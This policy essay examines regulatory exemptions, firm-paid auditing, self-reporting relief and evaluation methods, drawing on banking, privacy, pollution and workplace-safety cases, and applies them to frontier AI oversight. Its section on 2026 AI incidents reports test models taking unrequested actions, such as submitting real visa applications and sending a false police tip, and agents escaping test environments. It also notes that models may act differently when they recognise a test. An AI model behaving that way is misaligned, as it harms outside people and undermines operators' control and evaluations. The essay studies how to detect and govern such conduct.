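The simulation uses no data from real regulators and leaves out much of the problem with exemptions. In the model, the government matches incentives to the regulator's performance, every company must have a regulator, and the formal set-up assigns companies to regulators instead of letting them look for a lenient one. Under a typical exemption, a company takes part voluntarily, and it chooses and pays its own checker. The result is a good argument against paying auditors per violation found, but weaker support for having certifiers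 compete.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a later paper by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, adds users to the model and lets them decide whether to trust AI systems. It finds that regulation works better when users consider how well the regulators are doing. California and Virginia have both passed laws on outside verifiers, but neither appears to have adopted vigilant payments, so nobody has tested these payments on real AI auditors.

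### When firm-paid checking can work

There are good reasons to let developers hire their own auditors. Few people outside these companies know how to test a frontier model, and many of them work for small private organisations that a developer can hire quickly, whereas a state agency might take a year to recruit a comparable team. An auditor that works for several developers also learns which precautions are normal, and it has a reputation to protect.

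Gujarat provides some evidence for the argument about reputation. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), measured the accuracy of 17 auditors that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the engineers found, and for seven the gap was statistically significant. But a few were accurate, and they had stayed in business.

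Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy seemed to earn about 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, although with so few auditors this could be chance. The more accurate auditors' clients also received 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders, a statistically significant difference. The head of the pollution board said the board knew which auditors were good, so cleaner plants may have hired an honest auditor to show the board that they had nothing to hide.

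This worked because the board could treat reports from good and bad auditors differently. Most exemptions remove that discretion. If a pass from any qualified auditor gives the same legal protection, a developer may as well hire the most lenient one. A drafter could restore the incentive to hire a strict auditor by making the benefit depend on the auditor's record in re-checks, or by letting the regulator refuse reports from auditors with poor records.

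An auditor's reputation also reflects its quality only if its mistakes come to light. A wrong pollution reading can be exposed within days, but a lenient AI auditor could approve dangerous models for years, and look reliable the whole time, before one of them caused a disaster. Re-checks would give the market some information about auditors before that happened.

The number of clients matters too, because an auditor with 100 clients can afford to lose one. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that specialises in frontier AI might get half its income from one of them. It could easily care more about keeping that client than about impressing everyone else.

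A small market makes the Gujarat method harder to copy, but not impossible. Re-checking 20% of audits would mean examining about one of the six companies a year, and the other five would soon know that their audits wouldn't be re-checked. Rerunning a random fifth of the tests in every audit would be better. A state agency could assign auditors from an approved list for two years at a time, well before a model is ready, so that the assignment didn't delay the model's release. The agency would have to exclude auditors that sell other services to the developer and let an assigned auditor bring in outside specialists when it lacks expertise.

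Developers could fund audits without paying their auditors directly. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running SB 315, and a similar levy could pay for audits and re-checks. The expense would be modest for an exemption that removes an injured person's right to sue, but excessive for one that only saves a developer some routine correspondence.

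## Watching exempt firms and withdrawing the exemption

Even an honest audit goes out of date. A developer could pass in March, lose its best safety engineers in June and be more dangerous by December than it was before it applied. The regulator then has to notice the change and be willing to act on it, and the exemption can make both harder.

An exemption from inspection removes the visits that would show whether a firm still deserves the exemption. If inspectors visit a random half of all firms each year and recognise every violation, a firm that stops complying goes undetected for about two years on average. If they visit only a tenth of exempt firms each year, it goes undetected for about ten.

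Withdrawing an exemption can also hurt so many other people that the regulator won't do it. Suppose a firm can save 8 by dropping a safeguard, and would lose 40 without its exemption. Withdrawal would take away a product that hospitals rely on, so even a regulator that knew of the violation would withdraw the exemption only one time in ten. The firm expects to lose 4, less than the 8 it would save, so it drops the safeguard. A milder penalty, such as refusing the exemption for the firm's next product, might cost the firm only 12. But if the regulator would impose that penalty nine times in ten, the firm expects to lose 10.8 and keeps the safeguard.

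### The SEC's supervision of investment banks

In April 2004 the SEC voted to relax its capital rule for the largest American investment banks. The rule applied to a bank's broker-dealer, the subsidiary that trades securities. A broker-dealer had to subtract a fixed percentage from the value of each type of security it held, in case prices fell, and still have enough capital left. After the change, a broker-dealer could calculate these deductions with the bank's own risk models. The SEC expected the deductions to fall by about 40% on average.

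In return, the parent company accepted supervision by the SEC, which until then had little authority over it. The parent had to calculate its capital under the international Basel standards, keep a reserve of cash and easily sold assets, document how it managed risk, and let SEC staff examine the whole group. The broker-dealer also had to warn the SEC if its capital before the deductions fell below $5 billion.

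The banks had another reason to join. EU law was about to require foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group, and a bank without one risked supervision in Europe. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

Stephen Labaton reported in the New York Times in October 2008 that the SEC had assigned only seven people to examine the parent companies, which controlled more than $4 trillion in assets. The office had lacked a director since March 2007 and had not completed an inspection in the year and a half since a reorganisation.

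#### What went wrong at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008. Its reserve fell from about $18 billion on a Monday to $2 billion that Thursday, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend with help from the Federal Reserve. The SEC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, investigated and published *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* that September.

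The Inspector General found that SEC staff knew Bear Stearns held a large concentration of mortgage securities, had too few risk management staff, and had been slow to update its mortgage models. They also knew it had borrowed so heavily that its assets were about 33 times its equity, so a 3% fall in the assets' value would have wiped out nearly all the equity. The SEC staff did not make the bank reduce any of these risks.

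The SEC also weakened its own checks. It let four of the five banks into the programme, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. Staff then allowed the banks' internal auditors to do risk-control work that the rule reserved for outside auditors. The division that ran the programme disputed parts of the report.

Lack of information therefore explains only part of the failure. The SEC knew more about the parent companies than it had before 2004, and the rule let it restrict a bank's business, demand more capital, or make the broker-dealer use the standard deductions again. But the rule did not require the SEC to do any of these things, and by March 2008 reimposing the standard deductions would probably have frightened the bank's lenders and hastened its collapse.

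Bear Stearns also met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements until its final week. The liquidity standard was based on the assumption that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, but in March lenders refused to lend even against good collateral. A clause that withdrew the exemption only when a bank stopped meeting the requirements would not have helped.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September 2008. By then Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. Cox said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought that letting banks leave the programme whenever they liked had weakened the SEC's authority over those that stayed.

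#### Whether the rule raised borrowing

Many accounts of the financial crisis blame the 2004 rule for letting the banks borrow too much. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued in 2008 that the old rule had limited a broker-dealer's debt to about 12 times its capital, and that the five banks borrowed far more once the SEC exempted them.

Erik Sirri, who ran the responsible SEC division, answered in 2009 that the limit of 12 had not applied to the large broker-dealers because they had used a different test for decades. The capital rule had also never restricted the parent companies, whereas the ratios of 30 or more reported in the news were for whole corporate groups. A 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office supports him, since it showed that several of the banks had higher ratios of debt to equity in 1998 than in 2006.

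Sirri seems right that the SEC did not abolish a limit that was constraining the banks. A weaker criticism still holds, because lower deductions freed capital in the broker-dealer that the parent could use elsewhere. Borrowing rose relative to equity at all five banks between 2003 and 2007, but it also rose at many lenders outside the programme, and nobody has established how much of the increase came from the rule. The case is much better evidence about weak supervision than about the effect of the capital relief.

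### The EU–US Safe Harbor

The SEC had a few people watching the banks, but almost nobody watched the companies in the Safe Harbor agreement on personal data, which began in 2000. EU law barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the United States did not qualify. Under the agreement, an American company could receive this data without a special contract or approval if it followed seven privacy principles, on matters such as security and people's access to their own data.

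A company joined by certifying itself to the US Department of Commerce and had to renew the certification every year. It could check its own compliance. If it broke its promise, the FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive statement to consumers.

For *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?*, Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked the public list of Safe Harbor members in 2008. The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 remained after he removed duplicates, defunct organisations and lapsed certifications. Of these, 348 met the basic requirements of the enforcement principle, such as offering people an independent way to settle complaints. He also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

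Connolly looked at public documents, not at what companies did with data. A company that protected everyone's data could fail his test because its privacy policy left out a complaints body, and a company that sold all of it could pass. But he found the false claims by reading websites, which the Department of Commerce could also have done.

The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the scheme began, and had brought 39 by 2015. Most were against companies that claimed a membership they had let lapse. A few, including those against Google and Facebook, dealt with how the company had used people's information. The FTC usually ordered the company to stop, because it generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In terms of the earlier model of paper compliance, the chance of getting caught and the penalty were both low.

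European officials knew about these problems and found the exemption hard to withdraw. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the European Commission made 13 recommendations for improving Safe Harbor but left it in place, noting that revoking it would hurt member companies on both sides of the Atlantic. The European Parliament called for suspending it in March 2014, but the Commission kept negotiating.

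The EU Court of Justice ended the arrangement on 6 October 2015, in a case that began when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook. The court objected mainly that American national security demands overrode the principles and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy, so the ruling does not establish that member companies had misused data. But the court did say that self-certification is reliable only if someone can effectively detect and punish violations.

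More than 4,000 companies lost the exemption at once, including those that had kept every promise. European regulators held off on coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016, while many companies switched to standard contracts. Removing one dishonest company from the list in 2005 would have inconvenienced hardly anyone else, but withdrawing the whole scheme ten years later was a diplomatic problem and took a court ruling.

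### Relief for reporting one's own failures

Investment banks and Safe Harbor members had little reason to volunteer bad news. A regulator can give firms a reason by reducing the penalty for those that report their own violations. This exemption increases the regulator's information rather than reducing it, because a firm gets the lower penalty only by telling the regulator what happened.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains how a lower fine can lead violators to report themselves. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the regulator catches 10% of violators, so a violator expects to pay 10 on average. If the regulator offers a fine of 9.9 to anyone who reports their own violation, violators will report because they expect to pay slightly less, and breaking the law is still almost as expensive as before.

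Self-reporting also saves the regulator money. If 200 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule, checking 10% of all firms takes 100 investigations. Once the 200 have reported, the regulator needs only 80 to check 10% of the rest. *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Robert Innes, 1999) describes another benefit. A firm that reports a leak can repair it at once, whereas a firm that hides the leak may let it continue.

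The right discount for firms that report their own violations depends on how likely violators are to be caught. A regulator that catches half of them can charge those that report themselves almost half the full fine. If it catches nobody, it has to forgive the whole fine, and even then firms gain nothing by reporting. Discounts can therefore supplement inspections but can't replace them.

A full waiver of the fine is dangerous in this model because a firm can break the rule, report itself and keep whatever it gained. The model assumes that the firm knows about its violation. In practice, the firm may have to search for violations, and it will search less if every violation it finds leads to a fine.

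#### Pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with both problems in its audit policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000. EPA penalties have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the firm saved by breaking the law. The policy waives the first part for firms that report, but the EPA can still collect the second. Suppose a plant saved $50,000 by postponing a filter and would also owe $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it reports, it pays only the $50,000 and gains nothing from the delay.

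The full waiver is only for firms that found the violation through an audit or a compliance system, which gives them a reason to keep looking. A firm that stumbled on the problem gets 75% off the seriousness part, so the same plant would pay $100,000. The other main conditions are that the firm must:

- find the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required
- report it in writing within 21 days, before the government or a claimant would have found it anyway
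- correct it, normally within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another
- not have committed the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years.

The policy does not cover violations that caused serious actual harm or broke an earlier order or agreement.

#### Aviation

Pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976. NASA runs it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) punishes violations. NASA removes names before it shares the information. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years.

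Flying became much safer over those decades, though for many reasons, so it is difficult to tell how much the relief contributed.

Airlines have a separate scheme, and one case shows how it can fail. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. The scheme requires an airline to stop a violation as soon as it finds one. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for about another week, on roughly 1,450 flights, but an FAA supervisor still accepted its disclosure. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty only in 2008, after two of its inspectors had taken the matter to Congress.

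#### Whether firms that reported improved

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short tested the EPA policy in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They compared plants that had reported violations with similar plants that had not, before and after the reports. EPA and state inspectors visited the reporting plants less often afterwards. Those plants also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appears to have been justified.

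Plants chose whether to report, and the comparison could match them only on recorded characteristics, so an unrecorded difference, such as a new manager who took safety seriously, might have led a plant both to report and to improve. The result still suggests that inspectors were mostly right to trust these plants.

A companion study by Short and Toffel, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Plants were less likely to keep these promises if they had poor compliance records or had made them under an explicit threat of punishment.

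Another problem is that firms choose what to report. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations firms disclosed with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed ones were mostly minor, often failures to file or keep records. An agency that only counted reports could easily overestimate how much it was learning about the worst hazards.

### AI incidents in 2026

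Federal policy on AI incidents moved from threats towards relief in about two months. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had taken actions nobody had asked for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

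On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences for delay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). At its first formal meeting, six days later, the task force discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system.

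Three federal agencies then published voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. They ask developers to notify the government, and their advice also covers near-misses.

#### The November advice and the December memo

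The task force was more lenient at a private meeting on 12 November. It advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents. This account comes from an unnamed official quoted by Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*.

An official statement on the same meeting described narrower relief. According to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the task force discussed relief for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks on themselves. For AI developers, it discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents.

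In a memo dated 7 December, the White House told agencies to review their policies immediately and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026). Agencies are to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to report, and the White House expects them to propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026). Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, addressed the memo to critical infrastructure owners "and other sectors" in his remarks (The News International, *White House sends urgent message to private sector*, 2026).

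It remains unclear whether an AI developer could get relief when its own model caused the incident. A power company that reports a break-in is usually the victim, and forgiving it for imperfect security does little harm. But if a developer's agent broke into the power company, the developer caused the harm, and the threat of a penalty was one of its reasons to contain the agent. Agencies should write separate rules for the two cases.

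#### The case for relief

Many incidents happen inside a developer's own testing, where no inspector would see them, and threats alone have not made developers report them promptly. Reuters noted that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

Honest reports also expose a company to legal risk. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a claimant or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company with good lawyers will therefore put less in its reports.

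The federal government may not be giving up much, either. Legal experts told Eastland in October that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. If agencies would rarely have won a penalty, they do well to waive it in exchange for information.

#### The case against relief

Weak penalties also limit what relief can achieve, because a company has little reason to trade information for protection it hardly needs. Legislatures can instead require reports without offering relief in return. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed similar requirements.

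Waiving regulatory penalties for developers that report incidents may also leave their largest cost in place. Suppose an incident would cost a developer 100 if it became known, with 40 in regulatory penalties and 60 in compensation to the people harmed. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it, staying silent costs the developer 30 on average. If the developer reports the incident and the agency waives the whole 40, the victims learn what happened and the developer pays 60, so it still prefers to stay silent.

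Punishing concealment is better than also shielding the developer from victims' claims, which would deprive victims of compensation so that the government could get information. If a developer faces an extra penalty of more than 100 for hiding an incident, the expected cost of silence exceeds 0.3 × 200 = 60, so reporting is cheaper. Without any relief, reporting would cost 100, and the extra penalty would have to exceed 233. The relief therefore keeps the required penalty low enough to be credible, and victims keep their claims.

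In this example, the developer's expected cost of having an incident also rises from 30 to 60, so it has more reason to prevent one. This result depends on whether the victims can win compensation, which is legally uncertain.

Relief that starts when a developer discovers an incident can also reward the developer for not looking for incidents. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew, so a deadline of three days from discovery would have changed little. The EPA's approach, which gives full relief only to firms that search systematically, would have rewarded faster detection.

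Agencies could reasonably waive penalties for near-misses and for incidents that harmed nobody outside the company, if the developer was monitoring its agents, reported promptly and fixed the cause. When outsiders were harmed, agencies should reduce penalties only partly, if at all. A blanket limit on liability for 12 months would treat a developer with good monitoring the same as one that had switched its monitoring off.

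### Clauses for withdrawing an exemption

The table gives sample wording for an exemption that spares a frontier developer an outside review before each release. The periods and percentages are illustrative.

| Clause | What a drafter might write |
|---|---|
| Continuing reports | Every three months, the developer sends the agency its safety test results and a list of incidents and near-misses |
| Unannounced checks | Each year, the agency reruns a random fifth of the developer's tests without notice |
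| Suspension | The exemption stops automatically if a report is 14 days late, a re-check contradicts a reported result, or the developer has not contained a serious incident within 72 hours |
| Graduated loss | A first breach suspends the exemption for new models for six months; a second ends it for updates to existing models too |
| Expiry | The exemption ends after three years unless the legislature renews it, and the agency must publish an evaluation six months before that date |
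| Concealment | A developer that knowingly hides or falsifies safety information loses the exemption from the day it did so |

The banks' supervisor received reports but had too few people to read them, so the bill should set a minimum number of supervisors and charge exempt firms for the cost.

Suspension should be automatic when a breach is easy to establish, such as a missing report, because officials with discretion tend to find reasons to wait before suspending a large firm's exemption. Automatic suspensions will sometimes be wrong, so the firm should be able to appeal within days. The agency also needs the power to suspend the exemption of a firm that meets the condition but has become dangerous in a way the rule's drafters did not foresee, as Bear Stearns had.

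Reporting an incident should never trigger a suspension by itself, or developers will stop reporting. In the sample clause, the developer loses the exemption if it fails to contain the incident.

If a developer can lose the exemption in stages, the clause should state what a suspended developer must do to recover it. In Harrington's model of inspections, firms in the watched group complied only when they had a good chance of regaining trusted status. The bill should also make breaching the standard a violation in itself, as Illinois does when a developer breaks a federal standard it chose to follow, so that a firm that no longer values the exemption still has a reason to comply.

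A suspended firm also has to be able to comply with the ordinary rule. The SEC could have required the banks to keep calculating the standard deductions alongside their own, so that everyone knew how much capital the banks would need if they returned to the old rule. An exempt AI developer could keep the file that an outside reviewer would need. This takes extra work, but it means a suspension would delay the firm by weeks rather than cause a crisis.

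An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew an exemption, but they may do so without careful review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about digital threats. A stopgap measure keeps these protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend them to 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Repeated short extensions leave companies unsure whether they can safely share anything, but a nine-year extension postpones the next review for too long. An evaluation due before the vote would give legislators evidence on which to base their decision.

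The concealment clause should withdraw the exemption from the day the developer hid the information. If the exemption ended only when someone found out, the developer would stay protected throughout the deception, when people were most at risk. The clause should also let a court decide whether concealment occurred, because Michigan's exception for drug companies that misled the FDA became hard to use once a court ruled that the FDA had to find the fraud first.

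## Testing whether exempt firms became safer

When an exemption comes up for renewal, its supporters will probably point out that exempt firms have better safety records than other firms. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes this argument for its Voluntary Protection Programs. Since 1982, these programs have exempted workplaces with good safety systems and low injury rates from routine inspections, although OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

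OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*, an evaluation of 2021 data, reports that the 1,232 members outside construction had injury and illness rates 53% below their industries' averages, and estimates that these sites avoided 4,035 injuries. Because a site needs a low injury rate to join, the scheme may not have prevented any of those injuries. The same caveat applies to Arbel's argument that public honours make firms safer, which uses a similar figure of about 50%.

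### How selection can produce the gap

Suppose an industry has 300 sites of equal size. At 100 careful sites, 2 in every 100 workers get hurt each year, and at the other 200 sites, 5 in every 100 do. The industry average is 4 in every 100. If 50 careful sites join the scheme and change nothing, members will have half the average injury rate. Using its method, OSHA would credit the scheme with preventing half of the injuries expected at those sites.

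Comparing members with the 50 careful sites that stayed out would expose the mistake, because both groups have a rate of 2. It is better to also follow both groups over time, as in this invented example.

| | Injury rate before members joined | Injury rate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Similar non-members | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Whole industry | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

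Members end up 54% below the industry average, but similar sites improved almost as much without joining, perhaps because they bought safer machines. The scheme's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.1, or about 6% of the rate members would otherwise have had. This method assumes that members would have followed the same trend as non-members if they had not joined.

Luck can also mislead an evaluator. A site with 50 workers and an average injury rate of 4 per 100 workers a year would have six injuries in three years on average, but it has about a 15% chance of three or fewer. It could join after a lucky period and then look worse, even if the scheme did no harm. OSHA's entry rules allow this. Coglianese and Nash explain in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* that a site's three-year rate only has to be below its industry's average for one of the last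 three years. Small employers can leave out the worst of their last four years.

Sites that get worse may also leave the scheme, which improves the average of those that remain. An evaluator should therefore keep following every site that joined.

### What is known about OSHA's scheme

*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programs. OSHA officials told the GAO that they didn't need another evaluation because members' low injury rates were the best measure of success.

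Those rates were not very reliable. Among the sampled sites with available data, 35% reported a different rate from the one OSHA noted on its visit. One site reported zero when its rate was 1.7. Some workers also told GAO that managers used the scheme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. If such pressure was common, the exemption could have lowered reported injuries without making anyone safer.

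Some sites also did worse than the average suggested. At 12% of sites, at least one three-year injury rate was above the industry average. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites, and OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the scheme until their next scheduled review. The deaths are evidence of weak supervision, but they don't show that members were unusually dangerous, because GAO didn't compare death rates with those at other workplaces.

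*Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, found that OSHA still lacked sufficient controls to ensure that only exemplary sites stayed in the program. Coglianese and Nash cite its finding that 157 members, or 9%, had injury rates above their industries' averages.

#### Injury rates before and after joining

The only before-and-after figures that seem to exist come from a study that OSHA commissioned from the polling company Gallup. Simon, Wells and Abraham (2005) asked members for their injury records from the five years before they joined, and OSHA supplied the rates for the years after.

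| Year relative to joining | Injuries and illnesses per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Five years before | 5.7 |
| Four years before | 6.4 |
| Three years before | 4.0 |
| Two years before | 3.5 |
| One year before | 2.9 |
| First year after | 3.7 |
| Second year after | 3.3 |
| Third year after | 3.3 |
| Fourth year after | 3.4 |
| Fifth year after | 3.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came before the sites joined. The prospect of joining may have made them safer, and an evaluator who measured only from the date they joined would then miss most of the benefit. Or the sites may have applied because their rates had already fallen for other reasons, including luck. The higher rate in the first year after joining fits the luck explanation, but it could also come from combining two data sources.

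The figures can't establish whether exempt sites became safer. Only 66 sites gave a rate for the fourth year before joining, compared with 225 for the last year, so part of the fall may reflect a change in which sites answered. Fewer than half of the members responded, and the study had no comparison group. GAO concluded that the study's findings were not reliable or valid.

No later study appears to have followed members and similar non-members before and after entry. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* examined a different scheme during the COVID-19 pandemic and found only a weak and inconsistent link between enrolling and injury rates. Firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19 cases. These firms may have been more committed to safety from the start, and some may only have changed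 how they handled injury claims.

OSHA's exemption cannot free many inspectors to visit other workplaces and help the people there, because members make up only about 0.03% of the country's 8 million workplaces, by Coglianese and Nash's estimate. GAO found that expanding the scheme left OSHA with fewer resources for checking other sites. An evaluation should therefore count the staff time an exemption uses as well as the inspections it saves.

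### Results from similar schemes

#### Performance Track

In 2000 the EPA copied OSHA's approach with Performance Track, which offered factories and other facilities fewer routine inspections and lighter reporting. To qualify, a facility needed an environmental management system, a good compliance record, contact with its local community and commitments to do more than the law required.

Coglianese and Nash found that the EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants, or 75%, without visiting them first. The agency later credited members with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water, but it didn't know how much they would have saved without the scheme. Managers told the researchers that joining was easy because they already did most of what the scheme required.

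In 2007 the EPA's inspector general compared a sample of members with their industries. Of 27 members, 22 released less toxic pollution than their industry's average, but 13 of 35 had worse compliance records than average. The inspector general also assessed the commitments of 30 members and found that only two had met all of theirs. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious.

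Coglianese and Nash matched five members with five similar plants that had never applied. Toxic releases had fallen at all five members and at four of the five other plants. From interviews and a survey of 3,947 facilities, they concluded that members stood out mainly for valuing government recognition and seeking contact with outsiders. Five pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect on pollution, but the results don't support the EPA's claim that it had found the top performers.

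In two of three statistical models, applicants that the EPA rejected released about three million pounds more toxic chemicals than the facilities it admitted. This gap is weak evidence of what membership did, because the data cover 1988 to 2002 and most of them come from before the scheme existed. It shows instead which kinds of applicants the EPA chose. The agency closed the scheme in 2009.

#### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

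American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal gas disaster damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied pollution data on about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. At the time, the scheme did not require outside audits, and the trade association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

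Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger suggest that the result depends on which outcome is measured. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants, but reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A company may have more reason to prevent an explosion that would destroy its own plant than pollution that mostly affects its neighbours.

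ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and an outside auditor decides whether to certify a facility. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities covered by air pollution law. Certified facilities complied better with the law, even after a statistical adjustment for the fact that facilities chose whether to seek certification. The finding could still be wrong if the adjustment modeled that choice badly.

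#### Why the results differ

Outside checks may explain part of the difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001. Performance Track was closer to Responsible Care, because the EPA did not require independent audits of members' management systems until 2004 and its staff visited fewer than a third of members. OSHA's reviewers usually spend about four days at a site before admitting it, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether this helps.

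The threat of enforcement probably matters too. In Short and Toffel's 2010 study, plants kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Plants with poor compliance records kept their promises less often, which suggests that exemptions may not work well as a way to reform careless firms.

In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash draw a similar conclusion from research on voluntary environmental programmes. The most effective programmes seem to depend on strong community pressure and the threat of regulation. Even studies that detect an effect generally find a small one.

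Exemptions could easily do worse than Responsible Care or ISO 14001. Neither scheme in itself lifted a legal burden, so members still faced ordinary inspections and penalties. An exemption from inspection weakens the surveillance that seems to make firms keep their promises. The role of surveillance is plausible but not proven, because the two schemes also differed in their industries and aims.

### Designing a test for an AI exemption

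Suppose a legislature lets some frontier developers release models without an outside review if they follow an approved safety plan. An evaluator could measure four outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Incidents per million hours of use, with one definition for all developers | A developer that monitors its models well will find and report more incidents |
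| Results on hidden tests | A public body tests every developer's released models with questions it keeps secret | The tests cover only known dangers, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test |
| Audit deviations | Number of times the developer broke its own safety plan | A vague plan is hard to break, and a lenient auditor finds less |
| Time to fix | Days from a report of a flaw to a working fix | A quick fix may block only the example in the report |

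Hidden tests are probably the best main outcome, because they don't depend on a developer's willingness to report bad news. The evaluator should choose the main outcome before seeing any data. If an exemption changed nothing and the four outcomes were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant difference.

#### Finding a fair comparison

Random selection works well when an exemption covers many firms. Suppose 400 employers qualify for fewer inspections of their hiring software. The regulator could exempt 200 of them now, chosen by lottery, and make the others wait two years. Careful employers would then be about equally common in both groups, as dirty plants were in the Gujarat experiment. If a lottery is impossible, differences between state laws can help, as they did in Miller and Tucker's study of encryption.

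A lottery among frontier developers would produce very weak evidence. With six developers, the regulator could exempt three and review the other three. Even if every exempt developer did worse than every reviewed one, that result would occur by luck 5% of the time. Comparing states wouldn't help much either, since developers usually release the same model across the country.

The regulator could instead randomise updates to existing models. If six developers each released ten updates a year, it could exempt a random 30 of the 60 from outside review and run hidden tests on all of them. It should tell developers which updates are exempt before they start work on them. Otherwise they would prepare every update for a possible review, and the experiment would not show whether exemption makes them less careful.

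Suppose 20% of reviewed updates fail a hidden test, compared with 40% of exempt ones. One year of data would have only about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and two years about a two-thirds chance. If both groups instead showed a 20% failure rate after two years, the true rate for exempt updates could still plausibly be 14 percentage points higher. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not enough to renew the exemption, and the law should state in advance how much extra risk would end it.

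This design suits small updates better than new generations of models, which are rarer and may be more dangerous. It also can't test a liability shield, because a developer's fear of lawsuits affects the whole company rather than individual updates.

#### Keeping the data

An exemption from disclosure can make it impossible to test whether exempt firms became safer. Suppose exempt developers and ordinary developers each have ten incidents a year as a group. Ordinary developers must report all ten, while exempt developers voluntarily report only three. The exempt group would look 70% safer even though both groups had the same number of incidents.

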